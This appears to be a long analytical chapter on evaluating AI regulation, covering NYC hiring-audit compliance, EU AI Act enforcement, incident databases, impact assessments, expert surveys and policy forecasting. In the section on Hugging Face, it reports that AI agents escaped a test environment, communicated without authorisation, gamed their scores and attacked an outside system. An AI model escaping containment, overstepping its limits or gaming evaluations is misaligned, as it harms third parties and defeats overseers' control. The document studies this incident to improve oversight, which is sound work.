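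City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One weights its score at 40% and interviews and experience at 30% each, so the rules apply. The other weights the score at 30% and the interview at 40%, so they don't, and an applicant can't tell which employer is covered.

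### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job seeker might. In autumn 2023, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

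It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. But employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it, and nobody outside can see how they decided. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing document is a breach. They list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences:

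| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
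| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The data can still put bounds on compliance with the duty to publish an audit. If S is the number of employers whose tools the law covers, and the 18 that published reports are among them, then

compliance rate = 18 / S

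The compliance rate is 4.6% if the law covers all 391 employers, 23% if it covers 78 of them, and 100% if it covers only the 18 that posted reports. More students searching for longer might find a few more reports, but they could not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty is about how many employers the law covers.

The count of 18 employers that published audits is also imperfect. Some employers publish audits as a precaution when the law may not apply to them, and one attached a disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. The sample also included employers already known from an earlier search to have published audits, so the share that published may be lower among ordinary employers.

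Replies from employers don't establish the compliance rate either. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If it applied to the same share of all 391 employers, it would cover about 45 of them, and compliance would be 40%. But the 26 may not be representative, because an employer hiding a bad audit has more reason to ignore the email than one with nothing to publish.

A regulator could narrow the bounds by inspecting a random sample. Suppose inspectors visited 50 of the 373 employers with no published report and found ten using covered tools. That would imply about 75 such employers among the 373 and a compliance rate of 18/93, or 19%, with a 95% range of about 13% to 32%. The regulator would learn more about compliance from fifty inspections with access to company records than from searching every website in the sample again.

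### What the published audits contain

The published audits are a poor guide to the tools employers use. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. *Auditing Work*, the resulting paper, drew on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. At least one employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website, though it may have stopped using the tool.

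An employer has a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 for one violation that lasts a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination suit.

Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, which is a share of ratios rather than audits. If 2.3% of ratios are low, as in the earlier collection, an audit that reports 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of including at least one low ratio.

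In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by imagining that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If there were also 25 unidentified applicants, all of them women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32% (40/125), if none of the 25 advanced, to 52% (65/125), if they all did. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04, although the audit would report 0.8.

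Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published ratios and found that 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. They acknowledge that the calculation rests on an extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Some audits contain almost no information about the employer that published them. The law allows several employers to pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applications, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit can satisfy a compliance check even though it cannot show whether the tool discriminates in use.

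Researchers also struggled to follow the audits over time. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The city keeps no central archive, and some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old version could not compare the two.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

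These 17 violations are only potential, and some companies may have more than one, so the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The agency took the 32 names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies known to have published audits, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out such audits. The review therefore did not cover companies that published no audit, where the most serious breaches may be.

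The Comptroller's review provides strong evidence about the quality of the city's checks. If most of the 17 problems it found are real, the agency missed nearly all of them. Comparing two independent reviews can also help estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose the agency had found 12 violations and the Comptroller 17, with eight on both lists. The agency would then have caught eight of the Comptroller's 17, or 47%. If it caught the same share of all violations, the total would be about 12/0.47, or 26. The two reviews together found 21, so both would have missed about five. The estimate would be too low if some violations were hard for anyone to spot. The agency's actual review produced only one finding, which is too few for this calculation.

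Complaints are an even weaker measure of compliance. The agency relied mainly on them to find violations and received very few. But when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. At that rate, there is a 32% chance that none of four applicants who phoned would get through. Many applicants would not have known that software had assessed them, so they would not have phoned.

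The agency responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to look systematically for violations that nobody had reported. The number of violations it finds may well rise as it improves its handling of complaints, even if employers behave no worse.

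### The law's effect on discrimination

None of these studies measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The published ratios might rise from one year to the next because tools have become fairer, or because employers with bad results have stopped publishing them.

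The law might also lead employers to stop using a tool, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had done so for jobs in New York. Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaces the tool. If the software had an impact ratio of 0.75 and the recruiters who replace it have a ratio of 0.65, discrimination gets worse. The law does not require audits of human recruiters.

A direct test would require sending employers matched fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, in New York and in a comparison city, before and after the law took effect. If employers reply to about 10% of applications and the law halves a three-percentage-point gap in reply rates between two groups, researchers would need roughly 200,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They also can no longer collect the data from before the law took effect.

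The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a city department to conduct a narrower study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. The law does not cover private employers. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

### What developers of advanced models disclose

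Developers of the most advanced AI models publish more about safety than they once did, but much of what matters still happens out of public view. For example, many have published safety frameworks, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether staff followed them when a launch was running late.

Under one commitment in the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories must assign four responsibilities for risk in these frameworks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An outsider can check whether a framework assigns all four responsibilities, but not whether the person in charge of oversight could stop a launch.

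The commitment's wording is also open to interpretation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission report on how to interpret it, came out in October 2026, more than a year after the corresponding legal duties began. Evaluators who scored companies before then might have reached different results simply because they understood the commitment differently.

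Wang, Huang and colleagues encountered a version of null compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about those commitments. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief copy a model, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that met the criteria. The company might have poor security, or it might have good security and withhold the details to avoid helping thieves.

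| Evidence | What anyone can check | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the company promises | Whether staff follow it |
| Signature of the EU code | Which companies signed | What they changed as a result |
| Summary of training data | Whether it exists and how detailed it is | Whether it is complete |
| Reply to the Commission | Very little, unless someone publishes it | Most of its contents |
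| Published external test | The reported results | Whether the tester had enough access |

The code's signatories are public, but the European Commission's statement that most relevant providers are implementing the code is based largely on what companies have told the AI Office. The Office prefers to resolve problems through technical discussions with a company before using formal powers. A low number of formal cases could therefore mean that companies comply, that the discussions resolve problems, or that the Office has not found the violations.

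In its information requests of August 2026, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external testing and how they monitor models after release, according to Mondaq. It also asked the more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries to explain how they comply with copyright law.

A missing training-data summary is better evidence of a breach than a missing hiring audit, because every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary. A company can still dispute that it is such a provider. Calculating a rate of non-compliance also requires the total number of providers, since the 30 companies the Commission wrote to would be half of 60 providers but only a tenth of 300. Thirty is probably an undercount, because the Commission wrote to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in its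 informal discussions. Others may have taken part and still published nothing.

It is unclear how far companies had to cooperate. Mondaq describes information requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI systems, companies can decline a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading answer. If the same is true here, the companies that reply may be those with the least to hide.

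The European Commission has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers are especially useful because their information doesn't depend on what managers choose to disclose. The Commission will keep these reports confidential, so it may end up knowing much more about compliance than independent researchers.

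The AI Act's scope is also uncertain for the most advanced models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this may leave unreleased models outside many of the Act's duties. But the Commission expects providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the gap may be smaller than the commentary suggests. Until the question is settled, a missing safety assessment for an unreleased model could be either a breach or legal.

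Huxiu reports that California's SB 53, a law on advanced models, counts computation from later retraining towards its threshold, and that an Illinois law explicitly covers development. But the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, so a compliance study based on public documents would reveal more about released models than about those a company uses only internally.

### What incident databases leave out

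Incident records describe actual failures, which may make them more useful than compliance documents. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used them to check whether companies had the safeguards that regulations call for. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. They limited the period to 2020–2026, removed cases such as scams and deliberate misuse, and kept 480.

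Software then searched each record for signs that a company had met nine provisions drawn from the EU AI Act, the EU's privacy law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. It treated words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as signs that the company had withdrawn a faulty system. In 77.1% of cases, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on the market.

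This does not mean that 77.1% of the companies broke the law, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. News reports also rarely describe a company's internal monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues treated missing evidence as non-compliance for Article 72, but for the privacy law they classified 92.2% of the relevant cases as "insufficient evidence". Using that category for Article 72 too would have made the Article 72 result look much less certain.

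Compliance ratings differed sharply depending on who discovered the incident. Companies found 24 incidents through internal monitoring, and the researchers rated 21 of them (87.5%) as fully or partly compliant with Article 72. Journalists, users and other outsiders found the remaining 456, and the researchers rated about 24 of those (5.3%) as fully or partly compliant.

Mumtaz and colleagues warn against concluding that internal monitoring caused the better compliance. Only 24 incidents were detected internally, and companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways. The database also probably misses many problems that companies find and fix before anyone else notices.

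That last bias alone could produce a large difference. Suppose companies detect 1,000 incidents internally, 400 at firms with good procedures and 600 at firms with poor ones. If the firms with good procedures publish 5% of their incidents and the others publish 0.5%, the database would contain 20 cases from the first group and three from the second. Firms with good procedures would then account for 87% of the published cases, although they had only 40% of the detected incidents.

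Another problem is that the researchers used the way a company detected an incident as part of their evidence that it had complied with Article 72. Incidents that a company found through its own monitoring were therefore more likely to count as compliant by definition. The gap was much smaller under the American framework, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others. This ratio of 1.65 may reflect some of the same bias, since monitoring is also part of that framework. A fairer test would have someone judge compliance from company records without knowing who discovered the incident.

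### When better reporting raises the count

Even a database with consistent definitions can give the wrong impression of a trend. The number of recorded incidents depends on how many happen and on the share that people report:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported

Here is an invented example in which a law makes AI systems safer and also requires companies to report more of their failures:

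| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Share reported | 10% | 30% | tripled |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 210 | +110% |

If actual incidents fall by 30%, the recorded number will still rise whenever the share of incidents reported grows by more than about 43%. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the law had failed. Conversely, if companies become afraid of lawsuits and report less, the recorded number will fall while people suffer the same harm.

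Severe incidents may give a more reliable trend because they are harder to hide. Suppose their actual number falls from 20 to 12 while the share reported rises only from 90% to 95%. The number recorded then falls from 18 to about 11, close to the true change. But such small numbers vary a lot by chance, and a count of severe incidents is weak evidence about common, less serious harms.

Evaluators also need to know how much people use the systems. If actual incidents stay at 1,000 while use doubles, the risk per use has halved, but the total harm has not fallen. An evaluator should say whether a rule was meant to reduce the risk per use or the total harm.

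The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, but their answers may not be comparable. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and the two may define an incident differently. Before comparing their answers, the Commission would need to know how each company searched and how many model runs it checked.

### The Hugging Face investigations

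A detailed investigation of one incident can establish facts that a database cannot. In August 2026, OpenAI published its report on the July breach of Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. OpenAI acknowledged that models running with reduced safeguards had behaved in several undesirable ways, including communicating without authorisation and finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation the same day, which reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

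The investigations also raised the question of whether OpenAI could have acted sooner. Huxiu reports that, according to safety experts who investigated the incident, staff noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let training continue. If that is right, OpenAI had a warning about two months before the breach. Process tracing relies on records such as dated messages and logs, which can show what staff knew and when, and whether the behaviour in May resembled what happened in July. These records are weaker evidence that stopping training in May would have prevented the attack, because the same behaviour might have emerged in a later training run.

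One well-documented failure is enough to disprove the claim that a company's safeguards always contain its agents. It can also expose a gap in the law. The breach happened while the models were still in internal testing, which gave regulators reason to ask whether duties that begin at release should begin earlier.

A single incident cannot show how often such failures happen. The 58% figure (700 of 1,200 agents) comes from one event in which the agents exchanged messages and could influence one another. They were not 1,200 independent tests, so the figure does not mean that an agent in another evaluation has a 58% chance of attacking someone.

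The warning in May has the same limitation. If staff at AI companies had seen similar warnings in 200 training runs and only one of those runs led to a breach, the risk after such a warning would be 0.5%. If they had seen them in only two runs, one of which led to a breach, the risk would be 50%. Investigators who work backwards from the breach will find the warning in either case, but they won't find the runs in which no breach followed a similar warning.

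To estimate a failure rate, investigators would have to choose runs without knowing how they ended. Suppose an independent team examined the logs of 60 randomly selected training and testing runs and found no unauthorised communication. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/60, or 5%. If the team found unauthorised communication in three runs, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. The team would need the complete list of runs, because a company that chose the 60 itself could leave out the worst ones.

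## Cost estimates, expert surveys and forecasts made in advance

Before a government passes a rule, it has no compliance records or incidents under that rule to examine, so it has to estimate the effects, usually in a regulatory impact assessment. Officials may also survey experts, and some researchers now simulate the politics of a proposal with language models. These methods have produced fairly detailed estimates of what AI rules cost and who supports them, but very little on how much harm the rules would prevent.

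### The steps of an impact assessment

An impact assessment compares several possible rules with one another and with doing nothing. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) presents the results of the AI Act's impact assessment.

Officials begin with the baseline, which is what they expect to happen without a new law. The baseline usually includes some existing regulation. In its full assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission noted that the EU already had specific rules for drones and trading algorithms. The costs and benefits of those rules belong to the baseline, so officials should not count them as effects of the AI Act.

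They then list the options:

| Option | What the EU would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI |
| 2 | Write separate rules for particular uses |
| 3 | Set mandatory requirements for high-risk AI in all sectors |
| 3+ | Do the same, and add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | Set mandatory requirements for all AI |

Officials should next estimate the costs and benefits of each option compared with the baseline. Finally, they should show how uncertain the estimates are and which assumptions matter most. The Commission preferred option 3+, mainly because this option would limit costs while still covering the most serious risks. The Commission estimated that between 5% and 15% of AI applications were high-risk, so option 4 would have imposed requirements on roughly 7 to 20 times as many applications.

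The Commission gave figures for the costs but described the benefits in words. It expected the law to reduce risks to citizens' safety and rights, give providers legal certainty, and make customers trust companies that use AI. The summary does not estimate how many injuries or unfair decisions the law would prevent. We therefore can't subtract the costs from the benefits, and the conclusion that option 3+ was proportionate rests on judgement.

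This gap was reasonable, since nobody had reliable data on how often AI systems injured people or treated them unfairly. But it can bias a comparison of options, because the weakest rule will always look best if officials count only costs.

### Where the compliance costs come from

The European Commission estimated that complying with option 3+ would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025. It equated this with up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. The calculation is roughly

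compliance cost = AI investment × high-risk share × cost per euro invested

At a rate of 5%, a cost of €100 million implies €2 billion of investment in high-risk AI, and €500 million implies €10 billion. If a high-risk application attracts as much investment as any other, total AI investment would be €40 billion in the first case (€2 billion divided by a high-risk share of 5%) and about €67 billion in the second (€10 billion divided by a share of 15%). Most of the fivefold range in the cost therefore comes from the threefold range in the high-risk share.

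The headline figure excludes the cost of having someone verify compliance, which could be another 2–5% of investment. On €10 billion of investment, that is €200–500 million, and including it could raise the upper estimate to as much as €1 billion.

The estimate also depends on the assumed hourly wage. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the Commission had assumed €32 an hour for all the work, although AI developers and compliance staff earn far more. If the true figure were €64 an hour and all compliance costs were for labour, the range would double to between €200 million and €1 billion.

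The best-known rival estimate is much higher. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the cost at €31 billion over five years, or about €6.2 billion a year on average. If the Commission's figures are also annual, its formula could produce a figure that high only if nearly all AI were high-risk and companies paid the top rates for both compliance and verification, or if investment grew very quickly.

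The two sides disagreed partly about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to check and document its products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the think tank's analyst, Ben Mueller, included the cost of setting one up in his estimate. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies that make AI systems already had one. Mueller replied that the dispute was really about how many AI systems the law would treat as high-risk.

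The think tank also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute, responded that this misrepresented its figures, which were €193,000–330,000 to set up a new quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, so the €400,000 figure seems to be the most expensive case. CEPS pointed out that only a company with no existing system would pay the full amount, and that it would pay less for its next product.

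The Commission was right in principle to exclude the cost of quality systems that companies would have had without the AI Act. But if only most companies would have had one, the estimate should include the costs of the rest. Suppose 1,000 companies sell high-risk AI and one in five lacks a system. Those 200 companies would pay a total of €39–66 million to set theirs up, plus about €14 million a year. The estimate would be too low if it left out these costs and far too high if it charged them to all 1,000 companies.

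CEPS had a stake in the argument because its figures came from research for the Commission's assessment. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views. All the public estimates drew heavily on this small body of work, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

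### Savings without an impact assessment

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the amendments that later postponed the high-risk rules. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives an initial estimate of €297.2–433.2 million in savings for businesses, public authorities and the public. The range is too wide to justify the precision implied by the decimal places.

The 2025 estimate of savings from the amendments is comparable to the €100–500 million that the Commission estimated in 2021 for the original law's entire compliance cost. Yet the Commission said the amendments would not change the substantive requirements for high-risk systems. The 2021 estimate may have been too low, or the two figures may cover different costs and periods, since the 2025 estimate includes savings for public authorities. Without knowing which explanation is right, we can't subtract one figure from the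 other to find what the amended law costs.

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for these amendments, saying that they were technical and that there were no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. Instead, its staff wrote a working document based on existing data and consultations, including one that drew 513 responses and a survey answered by 106 small and medium-sized companies. Businesses are well placed to report what a rule costs them, but job applicants rejected by an unfair system are unlikely to answer a consultation on administrative burdens.

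Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply 16 months later, in December 2027. The length of this delay was an obvious choice for the Commission to analyse. It could have compared 16 months with six, or with keeping the original date and suspending fines. The delay allows any harm that the requirements would have prevented in those 16 months, but the Commission expected no change in the law's effect on fundamental rights because the requirements themselves would stay the same.

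### Break-even analysis

When officials can estimate a regulation's costs but not its benefits, they can use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. *Circular A-4* (2003), the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends this method when important benefits can't be put into numbers.

Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cause $100 billion of harm. If the rule lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by Δp, its expected benefit is Δp × $100 billion. The rule breaks even when

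Δp × $100 billion = $200 million

Δp = $200 million / $100 billion = 0.002

The rule therefore has to lower the annual probability by 0.2 percentage points. The harder question is whether that is plausible, and the answer depends on the risk without the rule:

| Annual risk without the rule | Risk at which the rule breaks even | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 20% |
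| 0.3% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | Impossible | More than all of it |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% a year should support the rule even if it works rather badly, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose even a perfectly effective rule unless it has other benefits. Both can see from the calculation that they disagree about the risk, not the cost of compliance.

It can also account for the chance that the rule doesn't work at all. If that chance is 50%, the rule must lower the risk by 0.4 points when it does work to average 0.2.

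The same method works for common harms. Suppose an unfair rejection by hiring software costs an applicant €5,000 in lost earnings. If the high-risk rules cost €500 million, the top of the Commission's 2021 range, they would have to prevent 100,000 such rejections to break even through hiring alone. Researchers could compare that figure with the number of people hiring software assesses each year, although the rules also cover many other uses.

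Break-even analysis does not show that the rule will deliver the required reduction in risk, and no one could confirm it later by counting catastrophes. Researchers would need about 35,000 independent years of observation with the rule, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in annual risk from 1% to 0.8%.

The method also can't show whether a cheaper rule could achieve the same reduction, who pays, or whether waiting for more information would be better. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of the harm. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the required reduction falls to 0.02 points. Analysts can make almost any rule break even by assuming a large enough disaster, so they should report the result for several sizes.

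### What expert surveys measure

Asking experts is one way to fill the gap on benefits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked for views on 98 statements in September and October 2024. The researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

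| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants were most divided on whether some thresholds should be based on training compute. They also disagreed on whether a developer should pause when its model crosses a capability threshold, and on whether models that anyone can download need separate thresholds. But they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable, which is consistent with the argument for using compute only as a first filter.

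The average expert answer on compute thresholds depended partly on who was invited to the survey. Participants from the private sector slightly disagreed that regulators should use these thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else tended to agree, with an average of 0.79. About 22% of participants came from the private sector, which implies an overall average of about 0.58. If half had, the average would have been 0.31, and if 80% had, it would have been close to zero.

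Neither group is obviously the better guide. Company staff know how developers plan training runs and how they might avoid a threshold, but they have a stake in the rules because their employers would have to comply. Regulators and campaigners have less inside knowledge and may favour rules that strengthen their own position. Nearly a third of the participants lived in the United States and another 30% in Britain or France, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in countries such as China.

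Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have influenced the results. They asked how to design thresholds without first asking whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants expressed doubts about that in their written comments.

Most of the statements also concern what governments or companies should do, so no later event could prove them right or wrong. A 2024 survey by Uuk and co-authors, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, instead asked 76 experts how effective they thought 27 measures would be against four kinds of large-scale risk. The three measures that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts rated each of these as effective against all four kinds of risk.

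Expert surveys, too, are evidence about expectations. If 60% of experts call audits effective, that doesn't show whether they think audits remove a tenth of the risk or nine-tenths. The experts surveyed had not seen how mandatory audits affect catastrophic risk, because no country had required audits for long enough.

Large samples help less than they appear to, since experts read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is as accurate as averaging

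n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. With 76 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three.

Expert judgement is still useful when little other evidence is available, and researchers can make it more informative. They could ask each expert for probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year, such as how many providers will publish a training-data summary, and then give more weight to the well-calibrated experts. This would test knowledge of the industry better than knowledge of catastrophes, but it would at least identify experts whose 90% forecasts come true roughly 90% of the time.

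### Predicting which laws pass

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of policy analysis. They collected 1,233 AI laws, bills and other policy documents and linked them to records such as votes, lobbying disclosures and company filings. Language models then predicted whether a measure would be adopted, which groups it would affect, and whether each would gain or lose. The test cases dated from 2024 or later.

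Counting correct predictions would be misleading because most bills fail. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, only 14 became law, so a model that always predicted failure would be right 97% of the time. Le and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on adopted measures and its accuracy on failed ones, which gives a model that always predicts failure a score of 0.50.

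| Information used to predict adoption | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The measure itself | 0.80 |
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| The measure and the events leading up to it | 0.89 |
| Only the titles of 329 US bills | 0.51–0.55 |

A simple rule based on where a measure came from predicted whether it was adopted better than a model given a description of the measure. The sample contained many failed American bills and many adopted policies from elsewhere, so jurisdiction alone predicted much of the outcome. Within the United States, models given only the bills' titles did little better than chance. This was a hard test, but it avoided the bills' summaries, which often hinted at the outcome.

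Models may also repeat outcomes from their training data instead of predicting them. The main model's training data supposedly ended in September 2021, yet it correctly reported four of six facts about outcomes from 2023 or later. A newer model correctly reported all six.

An earlier version of the system predicted whether measures would be adopted in 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025. It used language models to play politicians, companies and the public, each with its own interests. It was right 77% of the time (95% confidence interval about 63% to 87%), with 95% accuracy on the decisions Le and colleagues considered clear and 66% on those they considered hard. They now regard this test as superseded by the larger benchmark.

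Correctly predicting that a law will pass does not show whether it will work. Politicians may adopt a measure because it is popular and cheap for industry, and it may be cheap because it requires little. Le and colleagues recognise this in the earlier system, where voluntary company commitments are described as easy to adopt but toothless. The system ranked measures by multiplying the predicted chance of adoption by an effectiveness score. The researchers assigned that score themselves, so the most important part of the calculation was still expert opinion.

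Predictions of who gains and who loses don't replace missing outcome data either. A simulation of the 2022 chip controls correctly predicted that they would harm American chipmakers, and Nvidia later took a $5.5 billion write-down on H20 chips. But the simulation didn't cover whether the controls would limit China's computing power, which was their purpose.

The system came closest to judging effectiveness in a test on 11 government failures that official inquiries had investigated. Given a neutral account of the facts, a model picked the same failed safeguard as the inquiry in eight cases. Because every case was a known failure, the test can't show whether the model could predict whether a law will work.

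Other automated tools have a narrower aim. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score how strongly a proposal emphasises goals such as national security or civil rights, and state that the scores do not measure effectiveness. Such a tool could help a legislator sort through hundreds of bills, as long as nobody treats a high safety score as evidence that a bill would improve safety.

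### Forecasts conditional on a policy

A more direct approach would be to ask forecasters how likely a serious AI incident is if a law passes and how likely it is if the law does not pass. The difference between the two probabilities usually does not measure the law's effect, because the events that lead to a law are also evidence about the danger.

The earlier system's simulations show how strong this link could be: a licensing law for advanced AI had an 8% chance of adoption in normal conditions and an 82% chance after an AI-assisted attack on an electricity grid. The following example assumes these figures are right and adds some invented ones. There is a 20% chance that AI is in a dangerous period, in which such attacks have begun. The annual risk of a further serious incident is 20% in a dangerous period and 2% in a calm one, and the law halves the risk in both.

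| | Dangerous period | Calm period |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the period | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 82% | 8% |
| Risk of an incident without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of an incident with the law | 10% | 1% |

If the law passes, we are probably in a dangerous period:

(0.2 × 0.82) / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.08) ≈ 72%

If the law passes, the risk of an incident is therefore 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 1%, or about 7.5%. If it fails, the chance of a dangerous period is about 5%, and the risk of an incident is about 2.8%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would report that incidents are more than twice as likely if the law passes, even though the law halves the risk.

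Better questions can reduce this problem. Researchers could first tell forecasters whether an attack has occurred, then ask them to estimate the risk in that situation with and without the law. In the example, this would recover the true effect. But legislators may also know about dangers that the forecasters don't, so the two estimates could still differ for reasons other than the law. A question about a law that passes or fails by a single vote, or because of an unrelated court ruling, would come closer to a natural experiment.

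### Which estimates can be checked

The value of an advance estimate depends partly on whether anyone can compare it with what happened.

| Estimate | What would test it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the high-risk rules | Spending by a random sample of providers | After December 2027 |
| Share of AI that is high-risk | A count of high-risk and other systems | After December 2027 |
| Savings from the 2025 amendments | Costs under rules that never took effect | Never directly |
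| Experts' views on effectiveness | Outcomes with and without each measure | Unknown |
| Adoption of 68 pending measures in *GPS-BENCH* | Whether they become law | After 3 January 2027 |

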